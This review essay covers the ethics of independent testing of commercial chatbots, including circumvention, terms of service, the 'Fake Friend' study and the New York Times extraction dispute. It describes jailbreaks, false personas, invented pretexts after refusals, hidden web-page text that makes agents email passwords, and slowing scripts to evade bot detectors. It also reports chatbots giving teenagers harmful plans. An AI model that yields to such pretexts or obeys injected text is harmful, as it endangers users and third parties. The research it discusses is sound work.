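# The ethics of independent research on commercial AI products: circumvention, personal data and disclosure

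## What this research is and whom it can affect

Independent research on commercial AI products is testing done by people who do not work for the companies that sell them, including academics, journalists, campaign groups and hobbyists. They test chatbots, image generators and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or sending email. Often the tester opens an account, types a request that an ordinary user might type, records the response, and repeats this enough times to see whether the result is typical.

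An independent researcher who tests a commercial AI product usually has no permission beyond the terms of service, the contract that every user accepts. The test may involve photographs of people, or messages from people, who have never heard of it. Publishing the results may help users or help someone misuse the product.

### The model, the API and the product

A model is the trained system that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or a description into a picture. Software developers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests and receive replies. A consumer product, such as the ChatGPT website, puts more software around the model, and outsiders can see little of what that software does. It may add hidden instructions (a system prompt), choose between several models, search the web, draw on stored information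 about the user, or alter the answer before the user sees it.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine standard tests to seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the API and the website. Every system scored lower on the website, by 3.4 percentage points on average, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on one test of common-sense reasoning. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. The companies do not confirm that both routes lead to the same version of a model, so part of the gap may come from differences between model versions, but the gap affects website users whatever its cause.

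The gap between the chat window and the API can be much wider in long personal conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user drifting into mania or conspiracy theories over 20 turns. ChatGPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the two routes differed less, and the chat window did slightly worse. Through the API, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, but the larger differences are hard to attribute to chance.

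Anyone who wants to say what a product does to its users should test the product itself and report when they tested it. Testing on the website can burden a live service that other people are using, and may violate terms that forbid automated use. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a company's limit. Testing through the API is easier for everyone, but researchers may then blame a company for something its chatbot users never encounter.

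### Behavioural studies and their neighbours

A behavioural study records how a deployed AI product responds to inputs, without access to its code or its weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model). A recent example is *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that passed requests touching on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a different model. The researchers, most of them at a Boston hospital, typed 500 consumer health questions into the website by hand, and 243 of them (48.6%) went to the other model. Anthropic had put the figure at under 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers whole sessions of every kind and the study's covers single questions full of medical words. But Anthropic had not reported a figure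 for health questions, and the researchers needed only an ordinary user's access to get one.

Red teaming inside a company superficially resembles independent research, since both can involve trying to make a product misbehave. But the staff or contractors who do it have permission and can often see the system's internals, and the company decides what to tell the public.

In an invited audit, a company gives outside testers internal access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, base their definition of auditing on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and regard tests of public products as valuable but insufficient. But such access comes with conditions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform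 for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

People who type into a public website accept none of those conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as requiring that evaluators can use their own judgement, publish without undue influence from the developer, repeat their tests and continue them over time. People using a public website meet much of this definition, but they may not be able to repeat or continue their tests because the company can close an ordinary account.

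Seeing only inputs and outputs limits an outsider more on some questions than on others. In experiments on small models they had trained themselves, Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and computing power helped more than inside access in measuring unequal treatment of two groups. Inside access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in false answers. Behavioural studies are therefore a good way to learn what a product does, but they are poor at detecting whether its maker is manipulating the test.

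Security researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are specific weaknesses that let someone gain access or cause an effect the developer meant to prevent. For example, a line of invisible text on a web page might make an AI agent email the user's saved passwords to a stranger. A behavioural finding is a result about what a product tends to do. For example, a researcher might ask a chatbot 200 times how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day and find that 30 of the answers give a dangerous amount. Readers can use the painkiller result to protect themselves, but they could copy the invisible text, which is why security researchers often tell the developer first and accept an embargo, a period of silence before they publish. Much of the disagreement in this field is about results that fall between vulnerabilities and behavioural findings.

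### The audit tradition

The norms for this work come from two older fields. One is the social-science study of discrimination, whose main tool is the audit study. In an audit study, researchers take part in a process they suspect is unfair and see how it treats them. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some under the name "Emily" and others under "Lakisha".

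Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Auditing Algorithms* that audit studies waste innocent people's time, work only if nobody knows about them, and often aim to show that those people are breaking the law. They say scholars accept this because the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of principles for research on people, lets researchers weigh risks against benefits, and good evidence of discrimination is a great benefit.

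The justification fails when the research question is minor. In 2001 a Columbia University business professor studied customer service by writing to New York restaurants and falsely claiming food poisoning. The dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed turning the method on software, and set out five designs:

- **Code audit:** researchers read the algorithm itself, if the company discloses it.
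- **Noninvasive user audit:** users report or share what the platform showed them.
- **Scraping audit:** a script sends repeated queries and stores the results.
- **Sock puppet audit:** programs pose as users, usually through false accounts.
- **Crowdsourced audit:** many paid or volunteer testers use the platform and pass on what they see.

A test persona is an invented user with a stated age or situation, in whose name the researcher uses the product. The method developed from the sock puppet and the fictional job applicant. The 2014 paper favoured crowdsourcing, partly on legal grounds, and doubted that a few testers working by hand could gather enough data. That doubt is weaker for chatbots. Adiniaev and colleagues entered their 500 questions in four days, and the research assistants of Kirgis and colleagues pasted 560 turns of conversation into ChatGPT one at a time. Samples of this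 size are large enough to detect big effects, though not subtle ones.

Moving from landlords to software also changes the ethics. A made-up tenant takes up a real landlord's afternoon. In one of the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, and no dispatcher or nurse lost a minute over it. Deceiving a program is, on this score, easier to defend than deceiving a restaurant owner. (If a company has staff who review alarming conversations, some of the old cost returns.)

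The early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general and drew no conclusion about any one of them. The new audits are harsher in this respect, because an audit of a chatbot is nearly always about one named company. Sandvig and colleagues observe that this makes it more like investigative reporting, and they expected organised corporate opposition. Naming a company also makes mistakes more serious, since an error can now harm an identifiable target.

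### The Menlo Report

The other source is computer security, where researchers had long handled stolen data, malicious software and other people's machines with few shared rules. Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues (2012) tried to set some in *The Menlo Report*. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, and the participants included computer scientists, government officials and a representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. *The Menlo Report* keeps the Belmont Report's three principles and adds a fourth. The last column below applies all four to chatbots, which the report does not discuss.

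| Principle | What it asks for | For someone testing a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent from subjects; regard for people who are not the target but feel the effects; protection for those who cannot decide for themselves | Do not upload a stranger's photograph just because it is easy to find |
| Beneficence | A systematic weighing of likely harms and benefits, and steps to reduce the harms | Limit the load on the service; think about who else will read the results |
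| Justice | Fair selection of subjects; a fair spread of burdens and benefits | Do not collect one community's posts merely because they are the handiest |
| Respect for law and public interest | Legal due diligence; openness about methods and results; accountability | Read the terms of service first; publish the method and put a name to it |

The principles can conflict, and *The Menlo Report* does not rank them. Where laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, it asks researchers to have an ethically defensible justification and be ready to accept the consequences. That approach is sound, but it does not settle whether a researcher should break a clause against automated access.

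### Whether anyone is a human subject

American universities have ethics boards, called institutional review boards, that review federally funded research on people. According to Stanford's *Human Subject* page, the federal regulation behind them, the Common Rule, defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom" an investigator collects information by interacting with that person, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. A chatbot is not a living individual, so it does not meet this definition. Adiniaev and colleagues applied to no board because their questions came from a published set of de-identified searches and their answers came from software. *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* took the same position. Its researchers rewrote questions from public sources and removed the usernames.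 The only people involved were the professionals who rated the answers, and they gave written consent.

The reading is correct for studies like these, and there is also a practical argument for it. Claude Fable 5's first release was open to the public for four days, and a board could easily have taken longer than that to answer. *The Menlo Report* itself warns that trying to avert every risk can stifle useful research.

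On this reading, a board need not review the test, but people could still get hurt. If the tester replaces the published questions with a real person's medical letter, the same chatbot test may involve a human subject. The rule also depends on who runs the test. University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions* lists journalistic activities among those that do not count as research, so a reporter may be free to run a test that a professor would have to submit for approval. Some tests are dangerous even though they involve no human subject. For example, a researcher could get a model to write working instructions for a weapon and publish them, having interacted only with software.

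*The Menlo Report* offers a better test, which is whether the work has "human-harming potential". It adds that review boards often lack the technical knowledge to spot such risks and may wrongly exempt a project from review. An exemption is therefore weak evidence that a study is harmless, and the researcher still has to work out who might be affected.

### Who can be affected

Users have the most to gain from learning that a product gives bad advice. But a mistaken finding can harm them by frightening them away from something useful or reassuring them about something dangerous. Some studies also draw on user data, meaning the prompts, conversations, posts, images and account details that real users produce, and people who typed something private into a chatbot did not do so to help a researcher.

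Third parties are people who are neither the researcher nor the company and who may never have used the product, such as a classmate in a photograph or a former partner whose messages somebody pastes into a chat. They have the strongest claim to protection because they accepted no terms, usually get nothing out of the study, and cannot object to something they do not know about.

The company pays for the computing, and its reputation may suffer. *The Menlo Report* counts the owners of networks and platforms as stakeholders, but notes that organisations may warrant different consideration from individuals. The company's embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold a true result. A false or outdated result wrongs the company, and a product's behaviour can reverse in two months, so results can become outdated quickly.

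This research gives the public knowledge it can use to make laws, choose products and decide what to trust. It can also harm the public, because readers with bad intentions may exploit a published weakness before the developer can fix it.

This research can also affect the researchers themselves, who are easily overlooked. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects testers who keep to stated conditions. The material can also be upsetting to work with. Kirgis and colleagues had seventeen undergraduates grade the conversations about psychosis, mania and vaccine plots reply by reply. Supervisors can at least tell assistants beforehand what they will be reading and let them stop if they want to.

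## When asking becomes circumvention

A test of a chatbot's safety measures has to include requests that the chatbot should refuse. When the chatbot refuses, the tester can record the refusal and move on, or try to get past it. Getting past it is circumvention, which means defeating a measure the developer added to block an output or limit access. A finding that depends on circumvention has a different meaning from one that doesn't, and companies sometimes dismiss a test's results by calling the test "hacking".

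### What circumvention requires

Circumvention requires a working measure to defeat, such as a filter that scans requests, a model trained to refuse, an age check or a cap on the number of messages. A rule that exists only in a policy document is not enough. The tester must also do something that makes the measure fail. Someone who asks a question that a filter simply misses has not circumvented it.

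The best-known form of circumvention is the jailbreak, an input designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Opening extra accounts to get around a message cap is also circumvention, even if every question is harmless.

Circumventing a safeguard is not necessarily wrong. If a filter mistakenly blocks a nurse's question about a drug dose and she rewords it until it goes through, she has circumvented the filter without harming anyone. Such mistakes are probably common, given that the safeguard Adiniaev and colleagues studied diverted nearly half of their ordinary health questions to another model.

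### Forbidden requests, false context and break-ins

Asking for something that the usage policy forbids is different from circumvention, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI's policy, for example, bars people from using its services to harm themselves or others. A tester who asks for help with self-harm may have broken that rule, but if the chatbot simply answers, the tester has not circumvented anything, because no measure blocked the request.

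A federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, drew a similar line in a copyright case in December 2025. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of circumventing technological measures to reach its articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), Stein found that Ziff Davis had not shown that instructions telling bots to keep off its websites counted as a technological measure. The ruling interprets one copyright statute and does not govern chatbot tests. But it rests on a sensible distinction, which helped OpenAI in that case, between telling bots to stay out and blocking them.

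False context is anything untrue that a tester tells the product about who is asking or why. Examples include test personas and the invented scenarios that Reuters journalists used in their own test. False context becomes circumvention only when it makes a measure fail. A 13-year-old who registers as an adult to reach adult features has defeated an age check, but an adult who registers as a 13-year-old gains nothing, because a product that adjusts to the user's age should become stricter.

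True context can also change a refusal. A chatbot that declines to discuss a poison might help once a toxicologist mentions her job. That is ordinary use, since the developer presumably wants the model to take a user's situation into account. A tester who makes up the same job gets past the refusal by lying.

Breaking into a system means gaining access to a computer, an account or data without permission. A person who coaxes a forbidden answer out of a chatbot gets text in their own account, not access to things that belong to other people. AI agents blur this difference because the same technique can do either. A researcher who uses invisible text on a web page to get passwords out of an agent that holds only made-up ones has circumvented a safety measure, but doing the same to a stranger's agent is a break-in and may be a crime.

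### A scale of test practices

The table below ranks five practices by how much the tester does to defeat a measure. In each, the tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help a school pupil hide their drinking.

| Practice | What the tester does | What the tester has defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Asks how a pupil could hide being drunk at school | Nothing |
| Repeated request | Sends the same question 20 times and counts the answers | Nothing, if the tester stays within the product's message limits |
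| Test persona | Asks from an account registered to an invented 13-year-old | Nothing, unless the false details open something that the product would otherwise keep closed |
| Invented justification | Meets a refusal, then makes up an innocent reason for asking | The model's refusal, with very little effort |
| Input built to defeat a filter | Designs the wording so that the filter or the model's safety training does not react | The filter or the safety training |

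A plain request can produce very harmful material. AI Forensics, a research group, said that users of the chatbot Grok had needed no circumvention. So where a tester's method falls between plain asking and circumvention is a poor guide to how serious the result is.

Repeating a question is a harmless way to measure how often a chatbot gives a bad answer, but it becomes misleading when a tester stops at the first bad answer and publishes only that one. Chatbots vary their answers, so a model that refuses a question 95% of the time will still answer it at least once in 20 tries with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Publishing that answer alone makes a rare failure look normal, while reporting it as 1 answer in 20 lets readers see how often it occurred.

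Inventing a justification after a product has refused a request is a borderline case because it takes so little effort. It still counts as circumvention, since the tester knew the product had refused. If the false reason is in the first message, it is unclear whether it bypassed a restriction, because the product might have answered anyway. The tester can check by sending the same question without the false reason.

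### *Fake Friend*

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) used four of these practices. The Center, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, wanted to know what ChatGPT would tell vulnerable teenagers. In mid-2025 its researchers opened three free accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs.

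The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and worked through them in screen-recorded conversations of up to two hours. They also asked further questions that ChatGPT suggested when they thought these might lead to new harmful content. When ChatGPT refused, they gave a short, innocent-sounding reason for asking, and found refusals easy to get past this way.

In these conversations ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts. It produced a suicide plan for Bridget 65 minutes after the researchers registered her account. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges. Its story, which PBS published as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), reported that the chatbot typically warned against risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans.

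In a separate part of the study, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. This share, 53%, is the study's best-known figure. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse, and 44% for suicide and self-harm. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

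Nobody replied to refusals with a pretext in the API runs. One of the 60 prompts contained a pretext, but that prompt accounts for only 20 of the 1,200 answers. Leaving it out would put the harmful share between 52% and 54%, so circumvention had almost no effect on the headline figure.

The 53% figure is also weaker evidence about 13-year-olds than the personas suggest. The API runs did not go through the teenage accounts, and only one prompt gives an age, although several mention school or parents. The figure is best read as the share of harmful answers that almost anyone asking these questions would get.

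On average, 53% of the answers were harmful. All of these came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which drew a harmful answer about 89% of the time. Repeating the prompts showed that the harmful answers were largely consistent, not flukes.

The conversations produced harmful answers to 45 prompts and the API to 36, even though the researchers tried each prompt 20 times through the API. They could not fully explain the difference. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the chat product may make it more compliant. The pretexts or the momentum of a long conversation may also have contributed. A count of how many of the 45 answers came only after a pretext would have helped show whether the pretexts mattered.

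The personas did not bypass any safeguard, because ChatGPT neither verified ages nor asked for evidence of the parental permission that OpenAI's terms required for users under 18. The Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded that many of its prompts broke OpenAI's usage policy, and reported that OpenAI took no action against the accounts. The pretexts did get around ChatGPT's refusals, so that part of the study involved circumvention, though a 13-year-old could manage it without help.

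### The *New York Times* and the "hacking" charge

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, saying that they had copied millions of its articles to build products such as ChatGPT. It attached more than a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing or closely summarising its work. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, saying that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). OpenAI said this person needed tens of thousands of attempts and succeeded only by exploiting a bug with deceptive prompts. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

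Two weeks later, The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) called the charge "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its own articles, and that it had to do this only because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains its models on.

Neither side described anyone entering OpenAI's computers, so "hack" is the wrong word if it means a break-in. It is less clear whether the newspaper circumvented anything. OpenAI's term "bug" suggests that it did not, because exploiting a defect is circumvention only if it defeats a protective measure. Deceptive prompts could have tricked a model trained to refuse, but the opening lines of a real article contain no lie about who is asking or why. OpenAI has added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing articles, and getting around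 that filter would be circumvention.

The court has not ruled on whether the newspaper obtained its examples fairly. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge takes the facts in the complaint as true, as the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025) explains. On that basis, Stein let the newspaper pursue its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to copying by their users. According to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025), the examples were enough for the claim to proceed when combined with allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users.

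The prompting therefore helped the newspaper's case, but that success may not last. In its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the New York Times accepts that the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* has since "reshaped" the standard for such claims, and OpenAI has challenged the claim again.

By 2026 the argument had moved from whether the newspaper had cheated to what its results proved. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial, contrasts forced copying with everyday use:

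- **Real conversations:** OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%. The longest that any expert found ran to 43 words.
- **Ordinary test prompts:** questions about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 answers and no copying.
- **Adversarial prompts:** more than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 articles extracted 2.3% of their text on average, using techniques that "no ordinary user would conceive of".
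- **The publishers' own tests:** more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that the public cannot use, drew partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

Both sides now treat forced extraction as a legitimate way to gather evidence, since OpenAI's expert used it too. A single long passage copied word for word is good evidence that a model has memorised an article, however many attempts it took. But it is weak evidence of how often readers use ChatGPT in place of the newspaper, and the real conversations are far more informative about that.

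The newspaper and the other publishers suing OpenAI say that the sample of real conversations is unsound. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, they accuse the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of those they had requested (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Their own experts found similarly low rates in OpenAI's conversations, but that doesn't rebut the accusation if the sample was skewed.

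Some of the evidence comes from before OpenAI added its filter. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported an order to hand over 88 million conversations from that earlier period. Experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). If the 108 million include the earlier conversations, as seems likely from the arithmetic, copying was rare even without the filter. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 the judge had not yet ruled on the requests for summary judgment.

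### The argument for avoiding circumvention

The case for keeping to requests that defeat nothing rests on three premises:

1. The result shows what ordinary users meet.
2. Publishing the result hands little to people who want to misuse the product.
3. The developer's consent to the test is less in doubt.

Researchers who accept all three have good reason to avoid circumvention unless they need it. But each premise is weaker than it looks.

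#### What ordinary users meet

This premise depends on how likely real users are to do what the tester did, and whether the tester defeated a measure is only a rough guide to that. The pretexts in *Fake Friend* got past refusals, but teenagers could easily think of them. The newspaper's prompting may not have defeated any measure, but if OpenAI's count is right, hardly any reader would go to such trouble.

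A plain request doesn't guarantee a typical result either. The 53% in *Fake Friend* is the share of harmful answers to prompts that researchers chose because they were risky. To estimate how many teenagers receive such answers, you would also need to know how often teenagers ask such questions, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not measure. The 53% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.00012%, which covers conversations of every kind, most of them presumably unrelated to news articles.

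A very low rate can also mean many cases. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* reports that over a billion people use its models each week. If each had just one conversation, a rate of 0.00012% would mean about 1,200 cases a week. That may be tolerable when the output is a few dozen words of old news, but it would be alarming if the output were instructions on suicide.

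Determined abusers are a more serious problem. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon won't give up at the first refusal, and may need to succeed only once. A product could refuse every plain request in a study and still comply for anyone who spends a few hours trying to get around its refusals. So a study that avoids circumvention can show that a product is dangerous, but not that it is safe against deliberate misuse. The researchers should present their result as a minimum estimate of the risk.

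Somebody therefore has to test whether AI products withstand deliberate attacks for the worst harms, but that doesn't mean every outside researcher should. A campaign group that wants to know what teenagers encounter when they use a product learns little from an elaborate jailbreak, and then has to decide what to do with it.

#### What publication hands to abusers

Publishing the results of plain requests tells a curious abuser little that they wouldn't soon find out, because anyone could have typed the same words. A jailbreak, by contrast, may have taken someone weeks to find, and others can reuse it in seconds once it is published.

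Harmful behavior that a plain request can produce is the easiest kind to repeat. Abusers who read in a headline that a particular product will do something harmful for anyone who asks know which product to open and need no skill to use it. Publishing the finding carries the least risk when the failure is already widely known or the answer mainly harms the person who asks, and the most when few people have noticed the failure and it would harm others. Researchers who avoid circumvention therefore still have to consider who will read their report.

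#### Whether the developer has consented

A company that offers a chatbot to the public invites people to type questions into it, and a refusal or filter withdraws that invitation for a particular request. On this view, testers who stop at a refusal stay within what the company has accepted, even if it dislikes what they publish.

The company decides what to refuse, which is a problem because it could forbid testing in its policy or train its chatbot to refuse questions that critics like to ask. The newspaper made a similar complaint when it said OpenAI really objected to what the newspaper's investigation had exposed.

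The definition of circumvention gives researchers some protection, because a rule in a policy is not a measure. A company therefore can't turn an ordinary question into circumvention by adding a sentence to its terms. It could do so with a filter, but one broad enough to stop critics will also annoy customers. A company could still block a single known researcher's account, but its lack of consent would then deserve little respect.

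Whether circumvention is justified depends partly on whom the measure protects. A filter against suicide instructions protects users, so a researcher needs a strong reason to defeat it. There is much less reason to respect a block that mainly keeps embarrassing facts from the public. Necessity also matters, as the newspaper argued. OpenAI did not say what it had trained on, and prompting was one of the few ways an outsider could find out. Circumvention is easiest to defend when the measure mostly protects the company and no gentler method would answer the question.

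#### Whether lying to a machine matters

Some people would object, largely correctly, that the distinction makes too much of a harmless lie, because a chatbot is not a person and a tester who invents a teenager or a school project therefore deceives nobody.

The main problem with circumvention is what it can produce. A jailbreak that contains no false statement can still produce dangerous instructions, which are just as dangerous once published as those obtained by lying. A pretext still affects what a result shows. Parents who read that ChatGPT gave a 13-year-old a suicide plan will want to know whether it did so at once or only after it had refused and the user had given an excuse.

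A pretext can really mislead only the study's readers. *Fake Friend* discloses its pretexts, but its introduction mentions them in the sentence right after the 53% figure. A reader could easily conclude that the pretexts produced that figure, which would make the study's best evidence look weaker than it is.

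## Company terms, the law and promises not to sue

A tester who never tries to get around a refusal can still break a company's rules. AI companies' terms of service restrict how people register, how they collect answers and what they ask for, and a careful study may need to break all three kinds of rule. In the United States, breaking a website's terms is rarely a crime, but the company can close the tester's account or sue. Researchers have therefore asked AI companies to promise to do neither.

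### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI does not define unsolicited safety testing, but the plain meaning would cover a study like *Fake Friend*, even one that used no pretexts. The policies also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this comes at the end of a passage about training rival models, so it may mean only that running a benchmark does not count as training. A researcher's questions to ChatGPT about drug doses could fairly count as either an evaluation or an unsolicited safety test.

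OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set further rules for consumer use of ChatGPT and Claude, and both forbid several things that a study may need. OpenAI has separate terms for the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

| What a study may need | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting answers with a script | No automatic extraction of data or output | No bots or scripts, except with an API key or explicit permission |
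| Opening an account for a test persona | Registration details must be accurate and complete | Account details must be correct, current and complete, and users must be at least 18 |
| Getting past a filter | No bypassing of protective measures or safety mitigations | No bypassing of protective measures |
| Working out what software surrounds the model | No attempt to discover the underlying models, algorithms or systems | No reverse engineering |

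Under the registration rule, a tester breaks the contract by opening an account in the name of an invented teenager, even if the false details don't bypass any safeguard. OpenAI's rule about underlying systems is vague enough to cover comparing ChatGPT with the API to work out what hidden instructions the website adds.

Companies also ban categories of content, such as material that promotes self-harm. A tester who asks for such material usually wants to know whether the product will refuse, but OpenAI makes exceptions only for partners it has approved case by case. Google's written policy is more flexible. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids manipulating a model to get around its safety filters, but allows the company to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Google decides when to make them, so a tester may wrongly assume that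 a test qualifies. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. That is a strong reason not to run this kind of test from a personal account.

Anthropic's terms contain the most troubling clause for anyone who plans to publish. They forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that covers publishing a true but unflattering result. A court might refuse to read it that way, and the federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form terms that stop customers from publishing honest assessments of a product. The Act offers less help with the testing itself, because a term that bans bots doesn't stop anyone from writing a review.

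The rules for Grok depend on where people use it. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover Grok's own website and app, let the company end a user's access for any reason, or for none where the law allows. People who use Grok on the social network X accept X's terms instead. Since January 2026, those terms have listed "jailbreaking" as misuse, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

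Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five companies' terms as of November 2025. They concluded that the companies prohibit independent red teaming despite its importance, and that other research is at risk too. For example, OpenAI bars users from classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which is a large part of what computational social scientists do. They read the terms but did not interview researchers, so their findings show what companies could object to, not how often companies do object. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. It would help university researchers most, because journalists and hobbyists rarely have an ethics board.

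### Why a careful study may need a script

Wang and colleagues' comparison of chat websites with APIs shows how easily careful research can conflict with these rules. Companies advertise new models with benchmark scores, which testers usually obtain through the API. The researchers could check whether those scores held for the websites only by testing the websites.

Wang and colleagues needed about 51,000 answers from the websites alone, because they ran each of 1,458 test items five times on seven systems. Collecting these by hand at one a minute would have taken 850 hours, so they wrote a program to do it. For each question, the program opened a new chat, selected the right model and submitted the text, and it sent the same question to the API within seconds. They ran it from March to May 2026 on eleven newly created accounts.

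Besides being less accurate, the websites were less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% of the time through the API. The ranking of the systems also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%), so a website user who chose between them by API score would have chosen the worse one.

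Anthropic forbids bots on Claude's website. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which apply to the Enterprise accounts that Wang and colleagues used, forbid extracting data by any method except those the API permits. The study seems to conflict with both contracts unless the companies had agreed to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research. They advise users of their released program to comply with applicable terms, so anyone who follows this advice strictly cannot use the program on Claude's website without permission.

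Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours, both to reduce the load on the companies' servers and, as they state openly, to make the companies' bot detectors less likely to react. The second purpose is harder to defend, because a tester who slows down to escape a detector comes close to circumventing it and denies the company a chance to object. But a company that can recognise a test can also give it special treatment, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

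Only some of these results required automation. The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy (the tendency to side with the user). A few hundred questions typed by hand would probably have revealed that gap, but they would not have revealed a two-point difference in consistency. A researcher who wants to break a company's rules by using a script should therefore be able to say how small an effect the study has to detect.

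### Account bans and Midjourney

A company that objects to a test can close the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost access to products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often Midjourney's. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved.

The best-known case involves Reid Southen, a film concept artist and a co-author of the paper. In late 2023 he found that Midjourney's image generator produced close copies of film frames in response to short, simple prompts. He published the pictures, and Midjourney closed his account. He opened new accounts to continue the work, and Midjourney closed those too. According to Longpre and colleagues, the suspensions came without warning or justification. In such cases, unrefunded subscriptions soon add up to hundreds of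 dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again.

Midjourney also made its terms stricter. Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements* records that the company had previously threatened legal action over intellectual property only where a user's infringement cost it money. Under the new terms, the company threatens legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who uses the service "to try to violate" such rights. Someone checking whether the product copies films looks much like someone trying to copy them. Midjourney doesn't need to tell them apart before banning them, because its *Terms of Service* let it ban users "at any time, and for any reason".

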